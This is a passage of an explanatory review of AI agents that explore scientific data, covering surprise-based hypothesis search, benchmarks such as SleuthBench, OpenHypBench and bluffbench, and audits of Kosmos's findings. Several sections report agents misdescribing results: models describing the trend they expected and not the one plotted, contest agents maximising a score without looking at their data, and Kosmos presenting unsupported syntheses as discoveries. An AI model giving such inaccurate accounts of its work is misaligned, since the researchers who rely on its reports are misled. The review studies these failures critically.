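Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. Five datasets came from *DiscoveryBench*, 15 came from BLADE, another set of test problems built on real studies, on subjects such as mortgages, fertility and hurricanes, and the last was the collection of brain donors. They compared the tree search with four simpler strategies. In the simplest, the model proposed every hypothesis without seeing earlier results. In another, it worked along a single chain. The other two were also tree searches, a greedy search that set *C* to 0 and a beam search that kept the best 8 of 64 candidates at each level.

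AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than the other methods and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. Its rate of finding them hardly fell over the 500 hypotheses, while the other methods' rates declined. But when Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, greedy search did just as well. They think this is because o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates, which left less waste for the tree search to avoid. If so, the tree search may matter even less for the much stronger models that followed.

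These comparisons show only that the search is good at finding results that surprise the model, because the number of such results was both the reward and the measure used to compare the strategies. To find out whether people were surprised too, the team recruited annotators through the survey platform Prolific, all with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences. Three annotators assessed each of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets. About 67 percent of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery found with Bayesian surprise also surprised the annotators.

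The team then repeated the search with three other rewards, based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The annotators found 11, 15 and 21 percent of the resulting hypotheses surprising, respectively. The study's most useful finding is that a language model's direct report of surprise was a poor guide to what surprised people, and the change in its answers before and after a result was a far better one.

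The 67 percent figure needs some care, however. The survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis, on a slider from 0 to 1, rather than whether a result was surprising, so the scores presumably compare those beliefs with the test results. The median participant spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues call the annotators domain experts, though they only needed a degree in one of several broad fields. The overall figure is also higher than the figures for annotators with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject (64, 66 and 62 percent), so the team must have combined the ratings in some way other than a simple average. These problems don't remove the gap between 67 and 21 percent, but they do mean that the study compared the model's expectations with those of educated generalists more than with those of specialists.

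The same survey asked whether each hypothesis was interesting and whether knowing the answer would be useful. Here the rewards made almost no difference:

| Reward that guided the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human rating of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Asking the model about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
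| Asking the model about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

People's ratings of interest and usefulness stayed about the same despite a sixfold difference in how often the hypotheses surprised them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. That may be right, since people rated nearly everything at about three-quarters of the maximum and so distinguished little between hypotheses. But the table is equally consistent with surprising hypotheses being no more interesting or useful than the others. Either way, the study did not show that more surprising hypotheses are more worth investigating.

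### The model's ignorance and the field's

AutoDiscovery measures what surprises a language model, which can include things every specialist knows. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the model's surprise is "only a proxy for novelty to humans" and describe their aim as expanding the model's own knowledge. They expect the gap between what surprises the model and what is new to humans to close quickly as models improve, particularly models that can look things up, and they suggest including citations in the calculation.

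Better models will help with facts that are in the literature, but they might also have ranked the lobular cancer lead too low for the oncologists to follow it up. An earlier study had reported a similar difference, and a model that searched for that study before giving its prior would probably have computed a lower surprise. Removing everything already published from the list of surprises is therefore not always an improvement.

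Literature search cannot supply facts that nobody has written down. For example, a model that took the zero heart rates in the pneumonia data literally would have a very large surprise score when most of those patients recovered. The score cannot distinguish a mistaken belief about the world from a misreading of the data. The main protection is the researcher's own description of the data.

### Tests that are too weak

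Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises are expected effects that failed to appear, so a sample too small to reveal a real effect can produce a surprise by itself. Suppose an agent tests 100 correlations that the model expects, all of them real, with a strength of 0.2. In samples of 80, the size of the brain-donor dataset, about 57 of the tests would fail to reach significance at the 0.05 level. If the model went from 8 "true" answers out of 10 to 1 after each failed test, the run would record about 57 surprises, all of them mistakes. In this situation, a smaller sample would produce more false surprises.

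This is partly defensible, because belief is defined as the model's estimate of whether this dataset supports the hypothesis, and the data from 80 donors don't support it. But a neurologist who reads the lead wants to know about brains in general, and the ranking doesn't distinguish a hypothesis that this dataset fails to support from one that is false.

Agarwal and colleagues' checks do not settle the matter either. Two annotators from the team examined 175 of the agent's analyses of body weight and judged about 98 percent of them valid and faithfully coded. They considered whether the available data allowed each analysis and whether the analysis could help to confirm the hypothesis, but not how small an effect it could detect. The original prompt told the model to be critical of the evidence but did not mention sample size.

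The five-answer scale should help. If the model answers "uncertain" all ten times after a weak test, each answer counts as half a "true" and half a "false". A prior of Beta(9, 3) then becomes Beta(14, 8), and the mean falls only from 0.75 to 0.64. The weak test no longer produces much surprise, provided the model identifies it as weak. Weak tests would be much easier to identify if the agent could be made to report the smallest effect that each test had a good chance of finding.

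DiscoPER, the agent in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026), decides whether to accept a hypothesis without using the model's beliefs. It splits the data into two parts. It can adjust its code any number of times on the first part but can run it only once on the second. It accepts a hypothesis only if the effect size is at least 0.2 and the p-value at most 0.05 in both parts, and if the effect in the second part is at least 60 percent as large as in the first. Under this rule, a weak test causes the agent to miss a finding but does not create a false one.

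The drawback is that the rule accepts obvious findings as well as new ones. Weak tests also still have some influence on the search, because DiscoPER uses its list of rejected hypotheses to decide where to look next.

Noise can mislead a search for surprise in another way. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers on artificial curiosity call the "noisy TV problem". An agent rewarded whenever its predictions fail can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it will never learn to predict the next frame. AutoDiscovery tests a hypothesis and moves on, so it can't get stuck in quite this way. But its search returns to branches that have produced surprises, and a branch full of tiny subgroups, where results are mostly luck, could keep producing them indefinitely.

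The usual remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which an agent's predictions improve. Predictions of static don't improve, so the agent stops seeking it out. This remedy requires predictions that can improve. But Amayuelas and colleagues point out that a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while an agent uses it, and only the text given to the model changes.

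### Earlier results and later surprises

The 2025 version of AutoDiscovery did not show the model earlier results when prompting it for a prior. Suppose a model assigns a high prior probability to the hypothesis that fish evolve faster in larger river basins, and the data show no such link. If the agent then tests the hypothesis separately on each continent, the hypothesis can fail every time, and each failure counts as a new surprise, whereas a scientist would have stopped being surprised after the first or second.

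Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (June 2026) studied this problem in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They first showed experts in neuroscience and social science 50 of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses in each field, each with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The earlier results changed the experts' beliefs in about half of the cases. Of the hypotheses that had surprised the model, the experts judged the earlier results informative for 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, which means those findings might not be truly surprising.

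The remedy is to compare each result with an up-to-date prior. Before asking whether a hypothesis is true, the program retrieves the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, and adds them to the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting measure *non-stationary surprise* because the prior changes as evidence comes in. A result now counts as surprising only if the average answer after the test differs from this updated prior by at least 0.3.

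Agarwal and colleagues tried this on five datasets with runs of 200 hypotheses, using the newer GPT-5-mini to supply the beliefs. The fixed prior gave about 85 surprises per run, and the updated prior gave about 32 fewer, a net drop of 37 percent. A little over half of the original surprises disappeared, while new ones appeared equal to 16 percent of the original number. They attribute the new ones to earlier evidence that pointed the model in the wrong direction. Some of these may be worth a second look, since careful analysts often hope to notice results that conflict with the rest of a dataset.

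Showing the model every earlier result worked slightly worse than showing it 25. In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, showing every result also used more than eight times as much text.

Knowing which surprises were redundant did not by itself make the search better. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the old reward with the new one, the search produced almost the same number of non-stationary surprises. They had to change how the program picks hypotheses, and they did it in three ways:

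- It throws out a candidate if earlier results have already shifted the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- It prefers candidates that differ most in meaning from the hypotheses it has already tested.
- It removes duplicates during the run, where the earlier version had waited until the end.

Together, the changes raised the number of non-stationary surprises by 31 percent, or about 41 per run of 500. Removing duplicates early accounted for roughly half of that gain. The evidence again comes from the model's own measure. The experts had assessed hypotheses from the old search but were not asked whether the new search found better ones.

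This partly meets what Amayuelas and colleagues want from a curious agent, since the agent's expectations now change with what it has seen. The model itself still doesn't learn anything, and they leave open whether changes in the prompt alone could count as real learning.

The new filter discards hypotheses before testing them if earlier results seem to have answered them. If an early test was too weak and wrongly found no effect, the filter may block the later tests that would have exposed the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method could suppress hypotheses that deserve another look when the evidence is stronger or conflicting. This seems to me a serious drawback in a run where most results are findings of no effect.

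### Confident observers and real anomalies

An observer that does keep learning can have the opposite problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, argue that Bayesian surprise makes an observer "stubborn", because each new observation counts for less as data accumulate. Suppose an instrument estimates an average and then takes a reading ten standard deviations away from it. The Bayesian surprise is about 4.1 nats if the instrument has taken 10 earlier readings, but about 0.05 nats if it has taken 1,000.

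Their historical example is the J particle, which Samuel Ting's group discovered in 1974 and which lives far longer than other particles of its class. Physicists had measured so many short-lived particles that a single long-lived one would hardly have changed their estimate of the typical lifetime. A program that ranked observations by Bayesian surprise might have passed over it.

AutoDiscovery avoids the worst of this because it uses as many answers for the evidence as for the prior, however long the run has lasted. But its 2025 threshold had a similar effect on firm beliefs, as the reversal from ten "true" answers to one showed.

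One fix is to compare the observer with a beginner who has no prior data and would react strongly to the outlier. Wang and colleagues object that someone still has to decide what the beginner believes. They instead measure how much a batch of new observations changes the estimated *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They also derive the range within which this change should stay if the underlying relationship is stable. For 100 earlier observations and 10 new ones, with a 10 percent allowance for false alarms, the range is roughly −0.24 to +0.43 nats. A value above the range suggests that the observer has learned something new or is exploring very aggressively. A value below it suggests repetition, extra noise or a change in the process.

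Wang and colleagues first tested their measure on a toy system that returns the last digit of a number. The measure fell below the range when they fed in the same observation 100 times and when they replaced the outputs with random digits. It rose above the range when a new region of inputs began to produce outputs that had never occurred. Standard Bayesian surprise fluctuated without a clear pattern in most of these trials. They then simulated sensors mapping air pollution that changed over time. Adding the measure to four existing sampling strategies cut the average error by 24 to 76 percent.

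The simulated instruments could always take another reading, and the method depends on those further readings. It reacts only after at least two new observations, because one could be a discovery or an error. A single J particle would not have triggered it, so the physicists would have had to look for a second. An agent analysing a finished table of data cannot take that second measurement.

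## Whether agents detect patterns that are really there

A surprise score can only rank patterns that an agent has already found, so the argument for these agents also depends on their finding the patterns that are there. Real data are a poor test of this because nobody knows everything a real dataset contains. If an agent searches the breast cancer table and reports nothing about some gene, there may have been nothing to report, or the agent may have missed it. Published papers identify some of the patterns in a dataset, and *DiscoveryBench* scores agents against them. But a paper covers only what its authors looked for, so an agent that reports something else may be right. An agent that repeats the paper's result may also be remembering it from training.

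Some researchers test an agent by planting known effects or faults in a table and counting how many the agent finds. This measures what the agent missed as well as what it got wrong. But testers can plant only the kinds of pattern they have thought of.

### A test with known answers

Jia and colleagues built SleuthBench from six public tables on machine maintenance, bicycle rentals, road traffic, energy use in the steel industry, and house prices in California and in King County, Washington. They cut each table to 1,000 rows. For each test, one program adds a pattern to a table, a second checks that the pattern is visible in the edited table, and a third works out the correct answer.

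One of the patterns is an inverted U, where the outcome is highest at some middle value of a variable and falls on both sides. Suppose the table is the one on bicycle rentals and the variable is humidity. The first program adds the most rentals to rows with humidity near 60 percent, and fewer the further a row is from 60. The second program sorts the rows by humidity into five groups of 200. It accepts the table only if average rentals clearly rise and then fall across the groups, and the group with the highest average includes 60. The third program fits two smooth curves to the edited data and averages the positions of their peaks. If that gives 61, the agent has to name humidity and a value between about 58 and 64, because the scoring allows an error of 5 percent.

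SleuthBench has 17 kinds of question. Eight are about data quality, such as which category label really means "missing" or which column marks corrupted rows. The other nine are about how variables affect the outcome, and five of these involve interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Jia and colleagues wrote every question twice, once in statistical language and once as a business user might ask it.

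Six models answered the same 140 questions. Each could run Python code on the data table and revise its analysis within a limited number of steps. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column gives the results when the agents also had help, which I describe after the table.

| Model | Data quality | How variables shape the outcome | The same questions, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
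| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6 | 18.8 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2 | 29.7 | 65.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5 | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 | 51.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9 | 34.4 | 53.1 |
| All models | 83.8 | 41.9 | 68.0 |

The models did well on questions about data quality, though some of these were easy. In one, the agent is told that a yes-or-no column marks the records for review and has to identify that column. On questions about how variables shape the outcome, the best model scored nearly four times as high as the worst. The checking program had rejected any pattern that did not stand out, so the patterns were not too faint to find. Only 31 of the 223 wrong answers were partly right, such as naming the correct variable but the wrong peak, which suggests that the agents usually missed the pattern altogether.

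The help consisted of summaries of every column, correlations, lists of outliers, and the output of an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that fits a separate curve for each variable and a separate surface for each important pair, then adds them up. Caruana, who also co-wrote SleuthBench, and colleagues fitted a model from the same family to the pneumonia data. With this help, accuracy on the harder questions rose by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on data-quality questions hardly changed. Much of the agents' difficulty was therefore in choosing what to compute.

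The same help would probably be less useful on real data, because Jia and colleagues planted their patterns as exactly these kinds of curves and two-variable surfaces. It also gave GPT-5.6 Sol only four more correct answers out of 64, perhaps because stronger models already do much of this work themselves.

All of these scores come from questions that contain a large hint. In the statistical version of the inverted-U question, the agent learns that one variable has a peak, so it can fit a curve to every variable and pick the one with the clearest hump. A researcher with a new table doesn't know whether to look for a hump, a threshold, an interaction or a fault in the data. SleuthBench gives some idea of how much this matters. On the questions about how variables shape the outcome, agents without help got 51 percent right with the statistical wording and 33 percent with the business wording,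 which is less specific about the form of the pattern. For three different kinds of interaction, for example, the business question is just which pairs of variables "behave unexpectedly when considered together". GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, scoring 87 percent with the business wording and 73 percent with the statistical wording over all 140 questions.

### Why interactions are easy to miss

Jia and colleagues trace one wrong answer in detail. They planted an interaction between month and temperature in the traffic table. It raised traffic when exactly one of the two variables was above its median and lowered it otherwise. GPT-5.6 Luna compared several measures of interaction strength between pairs of variables, including mutual information, and chose weather description and month instead.

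The 28 weather descriptions and 12 months make 336 combinations, so 1,000 rows give about three rows per combination. Three random rows will all fall on the same side of the median a quarter of the time, so a measure that does not correct for such small groups will show strong "patterns" in any pair of variables with many categories. Jia and colleagues suggest this may explain Luna's choice. Luna picked the right pair when it had the fitted interactions to compare.

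The planted pair is also hard to see for a reason of its own. Suppose the effect is 400 vehicles an hour:

| | Temperature below median | Temperature above median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month below median | −400 | +400 | 0 |
| Month above median | +400 | −400 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither variable has an effect on average. Each has a correlation of about zero with traffic, and a linear regression on both gives two slopes close to zero. The pattern appears only when the analyst compares the four groups or adds a term that multiplies the two variables. An agent that first ranks variables by correlation and then looks for combinations among the top few will discard both variables before it tests their interaction.

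An agent could instead check every combination. A table with 17 variables has 136 pairs and 680 triples. At AutoDiscovery's average of 75 seconds per hypothesis, testing them one at a time would take almost three hours for the pairs and another 14 for the triples. But an agent can also write a short loop that tests all the pairs in seconds. In a small table, then, deciding to run the loop and choosing a sensible measure are harder than the computing. In a table of 20,000 genes, which has about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples, the amount of computing also becomes a serious problem.

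Detecting an interaction, where one variable changes another's effect, also takes more data than detecting a single variable's effect. With groups of equal size, the standard error is twice as large for the interaction, so detecting an interaction as large as the single-variable effect takes four times as many rows. Splitting three variables at their medians divides 1,000 rows into eight groups of about 125, and splitting five leaves about 31 rows in each group.

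Agents often start with simple linear models, which makes this worse. Posit (2026), a company that makes data analysis software, noticed that AI models sometimes add a fitted straight line to a plot without being asked. A straight line fitted to a symmetrical hump is flat, as is one fitted to either variable in the traffic example.

### Searching with fewer hints

In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) gave agents a question but no description of the pattern that would answer it. They simulated a supply chain in which goods pass from producers to a wholesaler, then to shops and customers. Some producers deliver poor batches of certain products. No column records quality, so the agent has to work out from orders, deliveries and falling sales which producers deliver poor batches of which products.

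The score is the number of combinations the agent correctly names, divided by the number that appear in either its list or the true list. If there are four bad combinations and the agent names three of them plus one that isn't bad, it scores 3/5, or 0.6. Łabędzki and colleagues tested 15 configurations, mostly models run at both low and high reasoning effort, in a total of 300 runs.

The average score was 0.36. At their highest effort, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.87 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.65, but GPT-5.4 at low effort averaged 0.37. Some runs scored perfectly, so the data contained enough information to solve the problem. A less ambiguous prompt and extra summary tables made almost no difference to the average, but when Łabędzki and colleagues weakened the signal, the average fell from 0.41 to 0.23. Most configurations also gave quite different answers when they repeated the same task.

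These results come from one simulated business problem, and stronger models have appeared since. They still show that it is hard to predict how well a model will explore data without knowing how much effort it was allowed, even if one knows which model it is.

OpenHypBench, the set of tests in *Searching for What Matters*, gives the agent only a table and the name of an outcome. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and Amazon, took column names and typical values from 15 real datasets and generated new rows from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. Each table has 53 to 65 variables and one to ten million rows, and the 15 tables contain 351 planted mechanisms. Under one of these mechanisms, customers who have not bought anything for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave.

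The researchers have the causal model, so they can test any claim an agent makes, including true claims about effects they did not deliberately plant. They set the causal variable to one value and then another, recalculate everything that depends on it, and compare the outcomes over 60,000 pairs of simulated cases. The agent must get the variables, the shape of the relationship, its direction and its conditions right. Its estimate of the effect's size must also be within 10 percent, which in the customer example means between 5.4 and 6.6 percentage points.

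| Method | Share of its claims that were correct | Share of planted mechanisms it found |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking variables by correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Language model that cannot run code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| HypAgent, the researchers' own agent | 0.47 | 0.51 |

By this strict standard, more than half of each method's claims were wrong. The comparison puts AutoDiscovery at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it looks for surprises and has no particular reason to report an ordinary cause. All the language models in the table were Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model from the same line as Sonnet 5, which came last in SleuthBench. Agents built on the best current models would probably do better.

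Surprisingly, the model that could not run code found a third of the planted mechanisms, nearly as many as AutoDiscovery and Claude Code, which could analyse millions of rows. It saw the column names, a summary of each variable and 1,000 sample rows. A good part of these scores may therefore reflect informed guessing. The researchers had asked Claude Opus 4.8 to propose the mechanisms from the column names, and another Claude model may well think of the same ones. Guessing is least likely to find the patterns that nobody expects, which are the ones scientists most want an agent to find.

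After HypAgent accepts a finding, it fits a model of the outcome using the variables in its findings so far, then searches the variation the model doesn't explain. This step, which is HypAgent's main idea, keeps the search from returning to the same strong effect. Without it, the number of duplicate hypotheses rose by 69 percent.

The most important step, though, was the slow one, in which the agent works out the thresholds, subgroups and possible confounders (other variables that could be producing the effect) for a promising variable. Without this step, the share of planted mechanisms it found fell from 0.51 to 0.15. HypAgent is still weak at detecting interactions, because its first filter scores each variable by how much of the remaining variation it explains alone. The balanced traffic interaction would score about zero and probably be filtered out.

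HypAgent did not fully recover 172 of the planted mechanisms. It never found a relevant variable in 53 cases, found one but described the relationship wrongly in 87, and got the size wrong in 32. Overall, it identified a relevant variable for about 85 percent of the planted mechanisms but fully recovered only 51 percent.

The 85 percent figure is arguably more relevant for finding leads, because a scientist who learns that the time since the last purchase matters can work out the threshold. But a wrong description can also be seriously misleading. In some of the planted mechanisms, the trend across the whole table is the opposite of the trend within every subgroup, and these were among the hardest for all the methods. Effects limited to one subgroup were also hard, and simple thresholds were unexpectedly hard too. The methods did best on effects that depend on a combination of columns, such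 as a ratio.

The researchers also varied the size of the tables, using a combined score that is high only when an agent's claims are mostly right and it finds most of the mechanisms. Increasing the number of rows from 10,000 to ten million raised HypAgent's score from 0.44 to 0.61, but most of the other methods did not improve. More rows help an agent only if it is already examining the right variables. Increasing the number of variables from 50 to 100, which roughly quadruples the number of pairs, lowered HypAgent's score from 0.61 to 0.45.

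### Agents that do not look

Some agents skip exploration. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that write and improve programs for prediction contests. On nine tables, neither agent explored the data unprompted. When the team put the results of a ready-made exploration into the agents' context, AIDE acknowledged them in 21 percent of cases and let them affect its choice of variables in 5 percent.

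This finding is easy to overstate, because the agents' built-in instructions told them to avoid exploratory analysis. Au and colleagues also made the exploratory analysis they supplied deliberately wrong, to see whether it would damage the results, so an agent that read it carefully and rejected it would have behaved well. Careful rejection can't be the whole explanation, though, since in most cases AIDE gave no sign of having considered the analysis. The agents also ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, because repeating the study with a leading one would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

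Agents built for contests are not typical either. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 agents in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that most concentrate on exploratory analysis, visualisation and modelling. The study by Au and colleagues is best read as a warning about agents with a score to maximise, which may never look at their data.

An agent that does explore also has to notice things nobody asked about. Posit's original test of this, bluffbench, has a model make a plot whose trend contradicts what the column names suggest, such as exam scores that stay flat up to 20 hours of study a week and then jump. Early models often described the trend they expected to see. In the hardest version, the testers secretly altered well-known datasets. Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the best score on this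 version rose from 9 percent in March 2025 to 73 percent in June 2026. Most of the remaining failures of the top model, Claude Fable 5, happened when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model.

In July 2026 Posit published a harder test, bluffbench2, which resembles an ordinary working session. The agent makes a few routine tables and plots, and then the user asks for another, which contains a subtle artefact. For example, a sensor may have stuck at one value, two columns may have been swapped, or someone may have filled in missing cholesterol readings so that they all lie on a straight line. The agent gets full marks if it mentions the artefact unprompted and half marks if it does so only when the user asks what it sees in the plot.

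Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best score, 16 percent. In SleuthBench, Fable 5 answered 85.5 percent of the data-quality questions correctly. SleuthBench's questions nearly always indicated that there was something to find, but the two tests differ in too many other ways for the gap to show how much such a hint helps.

Posit thinks the main problem is the models' vision, because they reliably pointed out the same kinds of artefact when the testers made the artefacts slightly more obvious. If so, the scores may rise quickly, as they did on the original test. But the agents didn't have to rely on vision, since they could run code, and a short program would show that several cholesterol readings lie exactly on one straight line. Posit reports no scores for human analysts, so it is unclear how many of these artefacts a person would have caught. Posit also makes a data agent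 that works in small steps under supervision, which gives it an interest in showing that more independent agents are not ready.

The unrequested fitted lines turned up in this test too, and models that added one were much less likely to notice the artefact.

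## What agents have reported from real scientific data

Real datasets come without known answers, so the evidence consists of what agents have reported and what people found when they checked. The fullest account is of Kosmos, an agent that the San Francisco company Edison Scientific announced in November 2025. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents seven of the agent's findings, in fields from brain chemistry to solar cells.

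A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks at once, some of which write and run code on the data while others search the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which its developers call a "world model", and uses that record to plan the next cycle. The developers consider the record their main advance because earlier agents lost coherence after a limited number of steps. A run lasts up to 12 hours and on average includes 166 analyses and 36 literature searches, in which Kosmos writes about 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a code notebook or a publication.

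### How often the statements were right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers behind a statement. They marked it as supported if their own analysis or literature search agreed with it, and as refuted if it did not. The paper gives only percentages, but only one set of counts fits them:

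| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

A synthesis statement combines or interprets results. These statements matter most to anyone choosing leads, because the claim that a pattern is important is always a synthesis. Code can show that a metabolite rose by some amount with some p-value, but not that the rise explains why a brain survived an injury, or that the explanation would be new to neurologists. Kosmos's synthesis statements were right in little more than half of the sample. With only 19 statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34 to 80 percent, though it is probably lower than the rate for the other two kinds of statement. The developers think this is because Kosmos tends to treat statistically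 significant results as scientifically valuable.

The 85.5 percent for data analysis is also weaker evidence than it looks. An expert who gets the same answer from the same table confirms the computation, but the pattern might not appear in a new sample. The experts did not judge whether the analyses Kosmos chose were worth doing.

Each finding in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five of them would be wrong, and the developers know of no reliable automatic way to tell which ones.

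### From mouse brains to a claim

One of the seven runs shows which part of the work was analysis and which was synthesis. A group working with Edison had found that switching on certain neurons in mice cools the animals, and that the cooled mice suffer smaller brain injuries. Mice with the same neurons switched on but kept warm were not protected. The group had measured metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use, in the brains of 17 mice: six controls, six cooled and five kept warm. Kosmos received these measurements before the group had published anything, and was asked to find which metabolic changes might explain the protection.

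Kosmos checked that the groups were balanced and converted the measurements to logarithms, because they covered a very wide range. It then compared the cooled mice with the others, tested which chemical pathways contained the most changes, and found that nucleotide metabolism ranked first. Nucleotides are the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and one of them, ATP, carries energy around the cell. In the cooled mice, levels of the raw ingredients for nucleotides were lower and levels of several finished nucleotides were higher. Cells can build nucleotides from scratch or recycle old ones, and Kosmos found in the literature that recycling saves energy in cold or oxygen-starved tissue.

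The human team had reached the same conclusion. Nine of Kosmos's top fifteen metabolites were also in the team's top fifteen, and the estimated sizes of the changes were almost identical (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match). Both analyses averaged the same numbers, so the match in sizes is less impressive than Kosmos picking out the same pathway from a whole table of metabolites, which took more judgement.

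Kosmos then went further than the team and tested whether the cells were building more nucleotides from scratch, assuming that the amounts of nucleotides would then correlate with the amounts of the starting materials. It found no strong correlation and ruled that route out. But the data record amounts at a single moment, which don't show how fast a pathway is running. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the conclusion as definitive. Strictly, the same objection applies to the recycling conclusion, which the human team shared. The sample also included only 17 mice, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

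How closely Kosmos matched the human analysis also depended on how people had prepared the data. In preliminary runs on this problem and two of the others, Kosmos produced different results and emphasised different things when the preprocessing changed. The developers mention those runs but do not show them.

### The findings presented as new

Mitchener and colleagues count three of the seven findings as reproductions of other people's work and four as new contributions. Of those four, two add support to existing findings, one is a method of analysis, and only one is a mechanism that the scientists who collected the data had not identified.

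That mechanism concerns the entorhinal cortex, a region where the tau tangles of Alzheimer's disease appear early. Kosmos analysed gene activity in the brain cells of mice aged 6 to 28 months. It found that in this region's neurons, genes for flippases become less active with age. Flippases are enzymes that keep a particular fatty molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane. On the outer side, the molecule acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos also found that genes microglia use to respond to the signal became more active, and it proposed that microglia remove the ageing neurons.

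The collaborators checked mouse data from another research group and found the same changes, though smaller. They also found a similar trend in human brains at an early stage of Alzheimer's. These checks make it likely that the change in gene activity is real. But they measured only gene activity, so they don't show that the signal reached the surface of the neurons or that microglia ate any neurons.

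Edison's collaborators in London had measured proteins in small pools of neurons, some with tau tangles and some without, from ten people who died with Alzheimer's. Before Kosmos received the data, people had arranged the pools in "pseudotime", an ordering that follows the build-up of tau and stands in for the passage of time. Kosmos compared the earliest third of the pools with the latest third and found lower levels of proteins from the extracellular matrix, the scaffolding around cells, in the latest third. It averaged ten of these proteins and fitted the average with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The breakpoint came at 0.58 on the pseudotime scale, after neurons changed from tangle-free to tangled at about 0.5, so Kosmos concluded that the matrix fails after tau builds up.

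The two-line model fitted better than a single line, with a p-value of 0.017. The collaborators then checked gene activity in a separate dataset and found that matrix genes were less active in neurons with tangles. This supports the decline but not its timing, since comparing two groups can't locate a breakpoint.

In April 2026 the team published its full study, *Spatial Single-Cell Proteomics Reveals Molecular Trajectories Of Tangle-Bearing Neurons In Alzheimer’s Disease* (Foiani, Bourdenx and colleagues, 2026), with two Edison researchers as co-authors. The abstract lists changes in the cell's machinery for recycling proteins first, then disruption of synapses. It doesn't mention the extracellular matrix, the subject of Kosmos's finding. An abstract has room for only a few results, so the omission is not a retraction, but the people who knew the data best did not include Kosmos's finding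 among the results they highlighted.

A third finding was that higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. The developers wrote in 2025 that laboratory tests of this finding were under way.

### An outside audit

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), researchers in Detroit and Toronto, tested Kosmos independently of Edison in *When AI Does Science*. They took three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public radiation biology datasets and checked, for each one, whether the genes Kosmos picked did better than thousands of genes picked at random.

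One Kosmos claim that did well was that the activity of the gene CDO1 before radiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells switch on a certain group of genes afterwards. Across 16 cell lines the correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39 percent of random genes matched it. A companion claim about the gene OGT failed. Its correlation was 0.23, which 34 percent of random genes equalled or beat.

A 12-gene score for predicting relapse in 248 prostate cancer patients ranked them better than about 98 percent of random scores did, but its accuracy was 0.613 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and its estimated effect on risk was ordinary. The last claim was that the activity of DNA-repair genes predicts a cell's response to radiation. The correlation was −0.40, but about three-quarters of random gene sets did just as well. Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result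 and one false one.

This tally probably needs adjusting in both directions. The "false" result came from four cell lines, and with four points even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083. The data could not establish or refute the claim, so Kosmos should not have reported it as a discovery.

The successful CDO1 result is less secure than it looks. If 0.39 percent of genes do as well as CDO1, a dataset of 10,000 genes would contain about 39 of them. An agent that can search the whole dataset for strong correlations will usually pick a gene from the top half-percent, whether or not that gene is related to radiation. Kosmos also used the literature to choose CDO1, which strengthens the result, but only tests on new cell lines could settle the question. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data Kosmos had analysed.

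### Starting from the data alone

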